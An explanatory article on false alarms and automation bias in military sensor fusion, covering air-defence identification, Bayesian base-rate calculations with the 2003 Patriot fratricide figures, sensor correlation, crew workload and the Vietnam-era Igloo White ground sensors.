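# False alarms and automation bias in military sensor fusion and target detection

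## Sensors, alarms and the crews who act on them

In military target detection, a false alarm is a report of a target or threat where there is none. For example, a radar screen may show a patch of rain as an aircraft. A system may also classify a friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile, which is more dangerous because the crew could shoot it down. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Both problems occur together when sensors and software report more objects than a crew has time to check. Crews have fired on their own side's aircraft as a result, and in 1988 an American cruiser shot down an airliner with nearly 300 people aboard.

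Hardly any modern force depends on a single sensor. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one picture of what is present and where, and crews act on that picture, often without seeing the object. The sensor-to-shooter chain runs from a sensor's first detection to a weapon's release and includes every human and machine decision in between. Air defence is the clearest example of the chain because its crews work under time pressure with highly automated equipment, and because US forces publish much of their air defence doctrine.

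### From echo to launch

Suppose a radar guarding a port receives an echo from something 60 kilometres away. If the object is flying at 250 metres a second, roughly an airliner's cruising speed, it will be overhead in four minutes. Everything done in response to the echo has to fit into that time.

The radar does almost all of the detection. It compares the returning energy with a threshold and counts whatever exceeds it as a detection. Raising the threshold reduces false detections from rain, birds and interference from other radars, but the radar then misses more faint objects, including some real targets. The crew influences detection mostly beforehand, through where they place the radar and how they tune it. If the radar misses an object, nobody later in the process knows there is a decision to make.

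Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the air-defence doctrine that the US services share, a detection becomes a track only after a machine process or a human operator has evaluated it. A track is the system's record of one object's position, its movement and the identity that a person or machine has assigned to it. Software can lose a track, split one aircraft into two tracks, or confuse two aircraft that cross. Units also pass tracks to one another over data links, and the Joint Chiefs caution that not everyone on the network may see the same identification data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a function on Aegis, the air-defence system of US Navy warships, that crews can switch on to remove tracks meeting preset criteria for clutter. This leaves crews with fewer tracks to watch, but it risks removing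 the track of a real object.

Software then classifies the track as a type of object, such as an aeroplane or a ballistic missile, by comparing its speed, height and path with stored profiles. The crew can question the result if they have the time and the knowledge. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked for more than 35 years on the Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, calls such software "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. It can label an aircraft as a missile if the aircraft's path fits a missile's profile, and the crew then think they have less time.

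Identification determines who a detected object belongs to. The main tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio question-and-answer system. An interrogator near the radar sends coded pulses on one frequency, and a transponder in the aircraft replies on another. According to RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, airliners and military aircraft both use Mode 3, so a Mode 3 reply alone does not show whose aircraft it is. Mode 4 is an encrypted military mode. Its successor, Mode 5, changes its code every few seconds instead of once a day, Asia Times reported.

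Both military modes depend on the other aircraft's cooperation, as DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, notes in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is not good evidence of an enemy, because the aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code, or may be an airliner with no military equipment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a 1991 US Navy training manual that concedes the IFF equipment itself may be faulty, but tells sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." This instruction treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility when the crew are least able to check it.

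The system also has to attach each IFF reply to the right track, which is sensor fusion in its simplest form. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) describes the civilian version. A primary radar shows air traffic controllers only lines moving across a screen, a secondary radar collects transponder replies, and the combined display adds each aircraft's identity and altitude. Engineers mount one antenna on top of the other so that both face the same way. If software attaches a reply to a neighbouring echo by mistake, the display looks as clear as a correct one.

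When electronic identification gives no result, crews judge an aircraft by its behaviour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this procedural identification. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile unless someone has positively identified it. A friendly pilot who is lost or flying a damaged aircraft looks like a rule-breaker. Crews may also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which the doctrine calls "guilt by association". Crews can also let the system identify tracks automatically. According to the Joint Chiefs, this can reduce workload and speed up identification in a crowded sky, but it can also lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection of the enemy.

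A hostile label alone does not justify firing. The threat assessment system ranks tracks by danger, and the crew add information it lacks, such as flight schedules, intelligence reports and the rules of engagement. That information can also mislead them, as when a warning of an imminent attack makes an ordinary flight look like the start of one. The 2023 edition of U.S. Air Force counterair doctrine requires a picture of the object "sufficient to support an engagement decision", according to the *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so the accuracy required varies with the situation. A commander facing many missiles at once may accept weaker identification, and more risk to friendly aircraft, to keep any missile from getting through. The number of false alarms that end in a launch therefore depends on the commander's choices as well as the equipment.

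Authorization has two stages. Commit authority lets a unit prepare, for instance by pointing a fighter or a missile battery at the track. Engagement authority lets it fire. Under centralized control, which is normal against aircraft, the battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, the battery engages on its own and headquarters steps in only when needed. Ballistic missiles leave so little time that commanders normally delegate the decision to the battery. Headquarters may know about friendly flights that the battery cannot see, but asking takes time. A tense crew can also mistake an order to get ready for an order to fire.

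At launch, the machine computes the intercept and guides the missile. Some systems, including the Patriot, let the crew abort a missile in flight, but the crew has only seconds to undo a mistake made several steps earlier.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists and engineers sort the reports of any detector into four outcomes, according to what the system reported and what was really there.

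| | A hostile target is present | No hostile target is present |
|---|---|---|
| **The system reports one** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The system reports none** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Marking an airliner as hostile is a false alarm and belongs in the upper right cell, no matter how accurately the radar measured the aircraft's position. The table classifies the system's report, not the crew's action, so a false alarm still counts if the crew catches it before anyone is killed. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on what share of the objects in view are targets, so the same radar's alarms can be more reliable on one day than on another.

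### Operating a system and supervising one

A weapon in semi-automatic mode fires only if a person authorizes it, while one in automatic mode fires unless a person stops it. Identification can have its own modes. An older U.S. Army manual for the Patriot lists automatic and manual identification separately from automatic and semi-automatic engagement. Aegis crews have similar choices. In one setting, Aegis picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who then fire. In another, it fires by itself at anything within set parameters, but the crew can halt it.

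Because identification and engagement have separate switches, a crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The crew then approves each shot, but relies on a label that software chose. If the approving officer has no other source of information, the approval adds a delay and very little checking. Hawley goes further, arguing that an automated system is fully automated in practice when its crew is poorly trained.

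Hawley distinguishes in-the-loop control, in which people make all or most of the decisions, from on-the-loop or supervisory control, in which the system runs by itself and people monitor it and intervene. Hawley describes supervisory control as a different job, and in some ways a harder one, because supervisors have to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens, lose practice in the skills they would need in an emergency, and have to work out what is going on before they can usefully intervene. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

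Armed forces accept automatic engagement because a crew that authorized every shot by hand could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The Department of Defense directive in force before 2023 permitted human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, other than people, in local defence of manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control. An air-defence missile in automatic mode fits the 2023 revision's definition of an autonomous weapon system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the revision defines such a system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and that it includes systems an operator supervises.

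The vocabulary of autonomy is unsettled. In air-defence doctrine, "autonomous operations" means only that a battery has lost contact with headquarters and its human commander now decides alone. People routinely conflate even the more specific terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

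### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft marked hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, for example when a crew assumes there are no aircraft nearby because none appear on the screen. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person rejects automated advice that is correct or more accurate than their own judgment. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's accuracy in the conditions of use. Accuracy measured on a quiet test range may not hold over a crowded coast.

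Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, measured automation bias and algorithm aversion by giving people advice that contradicted their first answer and coding each response. Following wrong advice counted as automation bias, and rejecting correct advice counted as algorithm aversion. Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice were good outcomes. The scheme is clear, but it judges a decision by its outcome. Someone who relies on a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally make an error by following it, and may still do better than someone who keeps overruling it. Whether one such error shows bias depends on what else the person could see and had time to check. The researchers acknowledge a similar difficulty in identifying algorithm aversion, since people may refuse to switch because they are confident in their first answer rather than because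 they distrust the machine.

Crews can shoot down the wrong aircraft if they trust an automated system too much or too little. With too much trust, they accept the system's label when it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat, as Kahn and colleagues say happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Their example of too little trust, where a crew overrides correct information, is the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner in 1988. By their account, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending. Telling crews to doubt the system would therefore have been good advice in 2003 but not in 1988. Distrust can also lead to deaths even if no one fires at the wrong aircraft, because operators may hold back an automatic defence during a mass attack and let missiles through.

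### What the evidence can and cannot show

Calculation can show exactly how error rates and the rarity of targets combine, but in war the numbers used are often guesses. Field records of sensors come from real conditions, but in many cases nobody checked what had set off the alarm.

Accident inquiries provide the most detailed evidence, because investigators can draw on system records and question the crew. But they examine only disasters, not the thousands of times when a crew trusted the same display and it was right, so they cannot show how often such trust leads to harm. Knowing the outcome also affects investigators' judgment. Hawley accuses an Army board of hindsight bias for concluding that an officer had enough evidence to stop an engagement after the missile had been launched.

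Experiments provide the missing comparison, since the researcher knows the right answer and can vary one thing at a time, but they lack danger. West Point cadets classified aircraft for Kahn and colleagues in 2025 in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The design also could not measure errors of omission.

Armed forces use AI in war on a large scale and in dangerous conditions, but they keep the records secret. Outsiders therefore rely on conflicting accounts from officials, leaks and journalists. Early reports held that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each target proposed by a system called Lavender, but researchers citing later newspaper reporting consider that claim probably wrong. Reforms made after accidents are also hard to judge because mistaken shootdowns are rare. Several years without one may be due as much to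 little activity in the air as to better training or software.

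## Calculating false alarms when real targets are rare

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still produce alarms that are mostly wrong. This happens when real targets are rare, because a small error rate across thousands of harmless objects produces more alarms than a handful of targets can. The calculation uses the hit rate (h), which is the share of targets that set off an alarm, the false alarm rate (f), which is the share of all other objects that do, and the base rate (b), which is the share of all observed objects that are targets.

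Among N objects, N × b are targets, and they produce N × b × h correct alarms. The remaining N × (1 − b) objects produce N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

PPV = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) applies it to an imaginary scanner that looks for explosives in air cargo. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner detects 90% of the items with explosives (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate), so it gives 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct. The developer sees the hit rate and false alarm rate, while the operator opens 590 boxes and finds nothing in 500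 of them.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. After an alarm, the odds that an object is a target equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by h / f. For the scanner, h / f is 18, which turns odds of 1 to 100 into 18 to 100, so about 15% of alarms are correct. A perfect hit rate would raise that share only to 17%. To make 90% of alarms correct at the original hit rate, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%.

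The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a luggage scanner for plastic explosives with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, cite an estimate that it would give five million false alarms for every real bomb. People who work with such a system may start to ignore its alarms. Cazares recounts a 1987 newspaper report about an American warship off Bahrain, where someone had switched off an audible radar warning because its frequent beeping was a nuisance. The operator was looking away when the screen flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

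### The Patriot figures of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles.

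If each sortie counts as one object, the base rate was 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02%. The hit rate was nine out of nine. The false alarm rate was 2 in 41,000, or one error for every 20,500 sorties. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives 20,500. Multiplying this by the starting odds of 9 to 41,000 gives odds of 9 to 2. Therefore, about 82% of the engagements were correct and 18% were attacks on friendly aircraft.

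Both error figures are right. A pilot about to take off would want to know the risk per sortie, which was one in 20,500, while an officer about to approve a launch would want to know what share of launches were mistaken, which was nearly one in five. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the second figure prompted the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre to ask for a study of the crews' performance.

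One error in 20,500 is very few compared with most detectors. With the cargo scanner's false alarm rate of 5%, the batteries would have fired on 2,050 friendly aircraft. The Patriot's problem was that friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles by 4,000 to 1, according to the Defense Science Board. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the error rates had stayed the same, 99.8% of the engagements would have been correct. The crews had trained to trust the software and ran the system largely automatically. The board considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks, but trusting the software was dangerous with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

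The number of sorties is a rough denominator, because some sorties were flown outside Patriot coverage. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports that the batteries were spread over eight countries. If only a quarter of the flights came within range of a battery, the rate was about one error in 5,000. But one flight could pass several batteries. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 batteries and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, which would make the rate closer to one in a million.

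Cazares shows that any detector searching open space has this problem. When a vehicle scans a road for buried bombs, the number of times it correctly gives no alarm depends on whether the road is divided into metres or centimetres. Engineers therefore often report false alarms per hour or per kilometre instead.

The 18% figure avoids the difficulty because it depends only on the engagements. However, it comes from just two errors in 11 engagements, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out any misclassified aircraft that a crew recognized in time, so it measures the radar, software and crew together.

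### Where to set the threshold

Designers and crews can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the alarm threshold. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain this trade with two overlapping curves, which show how strong the evidence tends to be when a target is present and when there is none. Where the curves overlap, the same reading could come from either case. A better sensor reduces the overlap by moving the curves apart, whereas moving the threshold only changes the mix of errors.

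The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of missing a target and F the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the right decision in the same case. If an object has probability p of being a target, firing risks a loss of (1 − p) × F and holding fire risks a loss of p × M. Firing is the better choice when p × M is larger. Combined with Bayes' rule, this becomes a condition on the evidence:

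likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the object were a target than if it were not. Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals.

At the 2003 base rate, the first term on the right is about 4,600. If losing a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the crew should fire only on evidence that is at least 4,600 times more likely to come from a missile than from an aircraft. In other words, they should fire when the target is more likely than not to be a missile. If the commander fears a chemical warhead, as the coalition did in 2003, and counts a missed missile as 100 times worse than a lost aircraft, the required ratio falls to 46. The crew should then fire at anything with at least about a 1% chance of being a missile.

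Suppose a sensor's readings for friendly aircraft and for missiles form two bell curves of equal width, with peaks five standard deviations apart. If missing a missile counts as equally bad as hitting a friendly aircraft, a system using the best threshold would stop about seven of the nine missiles and hit, on average, 0.6 friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. If missing a missile counts as 100 times worse, a system using the best threshold for that case would stop between eight and nine missiles and hit about 23 friendly aircraft.

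The crew's lower threshold is correct if a missile really would do 100 times the harm, so anyone who objects to the 23 aircraft has to dispute that figure. A warning of imminent attack lowers the threshold further. If the crew believes that one object in 101 is a missile, and weighs the harms as before, the required ratio falls to 1, and any evidence that even slightly favours a missile is enough. If the warning is mistaken, the crew is applying a sound rule to the wrong base rate.

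Differences in base rate can outweigh every other factor in setting an alarm threshold. In Swets and colleagues' HIV screening example, the best threshold ranges from a likelihood ratio of 3,000 to nearly 1, depending on the base rate in the group being screened. Yet few organizations calculate a threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force had more than 100 technicians at 17 bases use ultrasound to examine the same 149 metal specimens for cracks. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked specimen. Swets and colleagues also report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers complied.

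The rule assumes that people act on every alarm, but too many false alarms may reduce their compliance, or readiness to act on an alarm. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, added this effect to a model of weather warnings. When protective action costs much less than the damage a storm would do, forecasters following the usual rule should warn people even if a storm is unlikely. Roulston and Smith assumed, for simplicity, that the share of people who comply equals the probability at which forecasters issue a warning. They found that the best policy was then to wait until the probability reached about 58%. The exact figure depends on that assumption, and a military crew under orders may comply far more readily than the public. Still, a threshold set very low to avoid missing anything can leave people less protected if they stop responding.

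### Combining two sensors

Designers can also reduce errors by adding a second sensor. Suppose two sensors each have a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.02, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

If both sensors must agree before the system gives an alarm, the hit rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, and the false alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. If either sensor alone can trigger an alarm, the system misses a target only when both sensors miss it, so the hit rate rises to 0.9975. The false alarm rate rises to 0.0396, almost double that of one sensor. The table applies these rates to 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets.

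| Rule | Targets found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Either suffices | nearly 100 | 392 | 20% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Both must agree, a fifth of false alarms share a cause | 90 | 42 | 68% |

In the last row, the sensors' false alarms are no longer independent. A flock of birds, for instance, may set off a radar and a thermal camera at the same moment. Suppose a fifth of each sensor's false alarms have causes that always trigger both sensors. These shared alarms occur at a rate of 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004. The remaining false alarms, at a rate of 0.016 per sensor, coincide only by chance, which adds 0.016 × 0.016, or about 0.0003. The joint false alarm rate is about 0.004, about ten times the rate for independent sensors. Each sensor is still as accurate as before, so testing them separately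 would not reveal the difference.

More sensors of the same kind barely help. A third one with the same shared cause would lower the joint rate only from 0.0043 to 0.0040, because the shared cause would still contribute 0.004. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of problem-solvers, derives a similar limit for voting. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.1, a thousand votes are only about as steady as ten independent ones. The correlation in the two-sensor example is about 0.2, so any number of such sensors would be equivalent to at most about five independent ones.

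Shared causes also weaken the "either suffices" rule, because they make both sensors more likely to miss the same target. If a fifth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as heavy rain or an aircraft built to be hard to detect, the chance that both sensors miss a target rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%. Misses need not be as strongly correlated as false alarms, so *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates error correlations separately for cases that should pass and cases that should fail, before calculating how many committee members must agree.

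*Mine detection performance by fusing ground-penetrating radars and metal detector* (2000) assumed that false alarms are random and would seldom coincide, so it combined its sensors under a "both must agree" rule. But a buried piece of scrap iron can set off both a metal detector and a magnetometer, and may also reflect radar. *Sensor fusion performance gain for buried mine/UXO detection* tested those three types of sensor on a common set of background measurements. The best way to combine them, a majority vote, cut false alarms by a factor of only two to three when the system was finding 80% of the buried objects. With three independent sensors that had the error rates in the table, the same vote would have cut false alarms by a factor of seventeen. Shared causes of false alarms would explain the smaller reduction, but so would weaker individual sensors, because a majority vote removes a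 smaller proportion of false alarms when each sensor produces many.

Designers can account for related errors if they know how the errors are related. When errors are independent, the best method is a weighted sum of the sensors' decisions. Methods for related errors exist, but *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) notes that earlier ones require some prior knowledge of how the sensors' observations or decisions vary together. A military designer would have to collect this information in the weather and terrain where the force will fight, and against the enemy's actual equipment.

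### The right identity on the wrong track

The calculations so far assume that both sensors are reporting on the same object. Fusion software has to establish this first, in a step called data association. An error in this step can attach a correct identity to the wrong track.

Suppose a friendly aircraft and an unknown one are flying side by side, and the friendly aircraft sends a valid IFF reply. The software measures the direction of the reply and assigns the identity to the nearest track. If the measurement is off toward the unknown aircraft by more than half the distance between the two, the software labels the unknown aircraft friendly. With the usual bell-shaped measurement errors, the chance of this is about 0.1% when the aircraft are six standard deviations of measurement error apart, 2% at four and 16% at two. At a range of 60 kilometres, an error of one degree shifts the apparent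 position by about a kilometre, so aircraft in close formation are hard to separate.

If a friendly aircraft's IFF reply is attached to an unknown aircraft's track, the friendly aircraft appears not to have answered and the unknown one appears to be a friend. If the unknown aircraft is hostile, the crew has a potential false alarm and a miss at the same time, even though the radar measured both positions correctly and the IFF equipment received a genuine reply. Requiring both sensors to agree gives no protection, because their reports describe different aircraft. If software has split one aircraft into two tracks, the reply can attach to only one of them, and the other appears not to have answered.

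Networks add opportunities for such errors, because two units may hold separate tracks of one aircraft, or mistake two aircraft for one. The track number of an airliner changed while the crew of the USS *Vincennes* was watching it. In its review of the 2003 war, the Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". It wrote that people nonetheless tended to assume that air defence systems routinely matched their tracks and shared the results.

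### The person as a second detector

A crew member who reviews the machine's alarms works like a second sensor under the "both must agree" rule. Cazares calculates the benefit of a second check by sending the cargo scanner's 590 alarms to a better scanner. About one in seven of the items reaching the second scanner is a bomb, up from one in a hundred of the original items. The second scanner finds 88 of the 90 bombs it receives and wrongly flags 20 of the 500 harmless items. The share of correct alarms rises from 15% to 81%, but two more bombs are missed.

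This assumes that the second scanner performs well on the items that fooled the first. A human check also adds little unless the reviewer performs well on the alarms that fooled the sensor. The single sensor in the table produced 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If a reviewer approves 95% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 20 false alarms get through, and 82% of the approvals are right. If the reviewer approves 60% of the false alarms instead, 119 of them get through, and only 43% of the approvals are right.

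Testing the reviewer on randomly selected objects could miss this difference, because the machine's false alarms come from the 2% of harmless objects that look most like targets. A reviewer who is 90% accurate on the random selection may do much worse on those. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses independent human and machine errors as a baseline, but describes this as an idealized setting in which neither sees the other's answer first. A weapon crew usually sees the machine's answer before giving its own.

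Medical research shows that wrong advice can cause human errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured clinicians' accuracy on cases that an AI system had got wrong. The clinicians were right 63% of the time when working alone and 53% of the time when they saw the AI's advice. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, seeing its advice would have made no difference. The size of the effect may be different for missile crews.

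In the probability model of *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), a person using a decision aid is less accurate when the two tend to be right about the same cases, because the person is then less likely to be right when the aid is wrong. Accuracy falls only from 68% to 67% in the worked example, but the paper concludes that designing aids to imitate human experts may be a mistake.

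Adding a second officer has a similar limit. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), people's decisions tend to correlate more with other people's than with a machine's. Two officers looking at the same screen may therefore provide less of a check than two independent reviewers would.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person working with an alarm system may outperform the person alone only if the system's false alarm rate is fairly low. If a designer sets the machine's threshold so low that it flags everything, and relies on the crew to sort real targets from false alarms, the crew may make worse decisions than it would have made unaided.

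### How many alarms a crew can check

Even a skilled and independent reviewer needs time to check each alarm. Suppose a system gives 120 alarms an hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking every alarm would take 180 minutes of work each hour, but two operators have only 120 minutes between them. They can check 80 alarms, which leaves 40, or a third, unchecked.

The effect of unchecked alarms depends on the firing mode. In automatic mode, the system fires on an unchecked alarm as if the reviewer had approved it. If the reviewer who lets through 10% of false alarms leaves a third of all alarms unchecked, 40% of the false ones get through, and the share of engagements that are correct drops from 82% to 54%. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire on unchecked alarms, so the share of correct engagements stays at 82%, but the crew engages only 60 of the 95 targets that the sensor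 found. An armed force that expects to be short of operators therefore has to choose between more mistaken attacks and more missed targets.

The operators could check every alarm by spending 60 seconds on each instead of 90, although hurried checks are likely to be less accurate. Adding a third operator would provide just enough time each hour to check every alarm, but any burst of alarms would create a backlog. Hourly totals also don't account for deadlines. The aircraft approaching the port was four minutes away when the radar first detected it. If five such alarms arrive together, two operators finish the fifth check after four and a half minutes, when that aircraft has already passed.

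The number of alarms depends partly on the threshold, so the choice of threshold should account for the time operators spend on false alarms. Spending 90 seconds dismissing a false alarm does little harm on a quiet night. During an attack, it may leave the crew less time to check a friendly aircraft that the system has marked as hostile.

### Adaptive enemies and shifting base rates

These examples all use fixed error rates and a fixed base rate, but in war an enemy tries to change them. Suppose the enemy sends 200 decoys past the two independent sensors in the table, and half of them fool both. The "both must agree" rule now produces 104 false alarms instead of 4, and the share of correct alarms falls from 96% to 46%. Checking the extra alarms would take an operator two and a half hours. The enemy can also lower the hit rate, for example by flying on routes and at heights reserved for friendly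 aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who calls conflict environments "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and expects them to vary more than any data used to build and test a system.

Base rates shift even when the enemy uses no tricks. The Patriot calculation averages over 30 days, but missiles do not arrive evenly. In an hour with no missile in the air, every engagement is a mistake, while during a large salvo nearly all of them may be correct. Cazares suggests estimating the base rate from historical records and intelligence, and warns that it varies with time and place. A crew would need an estimate for the next few minutes over its own position, which a monthly average cannot provide.

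## Field records of unattended ground sensors

Unattended ground sensors are left in place to detect and report people or vehicles by vibration, sound, heat or magnetism. US aircraft dropped thousands of them on Laos during the Vietnam War, and by 2005 the US Border Patrol had more than 11,000 along US land borders. If someone found out what set off the alarms, the sensors' records can provide real error rates to use in calculations instead of assumed ones.

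### What sets off a ground sensor

A seismic sensor contains a geophone, which converts ground vibration into an electrical signal. Like a radar, the sensor registers a detection whenever the signal exceeds a threshold. Vibrations from footsteps are faint and fade quickly with distance. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official US Air Force history, the seismic sensors used in the Vietnam War could detect people on foot at no more than 165 feet (50 metres), and their range was up to 40% shorter in rain forest.

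An acoustic sensor is a microphone with a radio. Those in Laos picked up sounds from every direction, as far as a kilometre away, so a listener might not know which road a truck was on. A magnetic sensor responds when a steel object, such as a vehicle or a rifle, disturbs the surrounding magnetic field. A passive infrared sensor responds to heat moving across its field of view.

Many harmless things have the same effects. A cow shakes the ground and gives off heat, and thunder and low-flying aircraft can set off a microphone. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design guide, lists trains, road vehicles, aircraft on runways and quarry explosions as causes of false alarms in vibration sensors. For outdoor sensors in general, it also lists animals, reflected light and radiated heat. Friendly traffic is a problem for all four types, because a patrol's truck shakes the ground just as an enemy's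 does and the sensor has no equivalent of IFF.

Ground conditions also affect seismic sensors. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Target Detection and Classification Using Seismic and PIR Sensors* summarizes research from 2012 by the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. The researchers buried geophones about 15 centimetres deep beside a trail, put infrared sensors next to them, and had people, donkeys, mules, horses and all-terrain vehicles pass about five metres away. Seismic sensors cover all directions at long range, but their signals vary with the site. Soil doesn't affect infrared sensors, which cover less than a half-circle. The researchers recommended using the two together because their weaknesses differ.

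### Igloo White

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and paths through southern Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in South Vietnam. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops to stop the trucks. Instead, it set up a secret sensor system called Igloo White, which began working in late 1967. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes how aircraft dropped the sensors and other aircraft circling overhead relayed their radio signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. The Air Force's Task Force Alpha ran the centre. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors dropped at 20,000. More than 800 were in place at once in the dry season of 1970–71.

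The sensors lay in strings along known roads. One activation meant little, but a passing convoy set off the sensors in order. Task Force Alpha estimated the convoy's direction, speed and size from the sequence and timing of the activations. An officer at the centre assessed the target, and a nearby controller could call in aircraft directly. In other areas, the centre passed the report to a command aircraft, which sent a gunship or a forward air controller, a pilot who finds targets for other aircraft. A general who watched the centre in 1970–71 found that it was locating trucks within five minutes.

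In most attacks, the crew still had to find the truck with flares, infrared or a night-vision device. A technique called Commando Bolt skipped this step. When certain sensors reported a convoy, fighter-bombers bombed map coordinates calculated from the sensor string's position, so the sensors' report was the only evidence of a target. Nalty quotes Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, the command in charge of the campaign, as doubting that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" that way.

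Some signals were certainly false. Task Force Alpha's chief of targeting recalled a tape of voices, supposedly from a sensor in the jungle, that might have been radio interference from an American airfield or the Saigon police. Lightning set off a sensor designed to detect the ignition systems of petrol engines. The North Vietnamese could also play recorded truck noises near a sensor they had found.

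A second kind of sensor, the engine detector, helped the centre to sort these signals. In a trial in spring 1971, Task Force Alpha placed 44 engine detectors among its other sensors, and they agreed with the seismic and acoustic ones about 80% of the time. They were more useful for finding truck parks. Technicians normally switched on microphones at random and found trucks 6% of the time, but when they listened only after a nearby engine detector had reported activity, they found trucks 50% of the time. The improvement came from a higher base rate of trucks at the places where technicians listened, since the microphones themselves were no better than before. The other half of the reports remained doubtful, because when the microphone picked up nothing, the engine detector could have responded to lightning or to a truck that had just switched off its engine.

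Nobody could calculate a false alarm rate for Igloo White as a whole, because no one on the ground routinely checked what had passed the sensors. The Air Force judged the campaign mainly by the number of trucks it destroyed, which no one routinely checked on the ground either. One wing commander told interviewers that a truck counted as destroyed only if it blew up or burned. But aircrews made that judgment at night, from the air and often under fire, and a bomb exploding beside a truck also produces a flash. In combat trials of the B-57G, a bomber modified to hunt trucks, crews claimed to have destroyed 363 of the 565 trucks they attacked, but in most cases there was no wreck on the road to confirm the claim. Gunship crews tried to videotape their attacks, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras. Analysts could confirm at most half of the reported hits, not all of which would have destroyed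 the truck.

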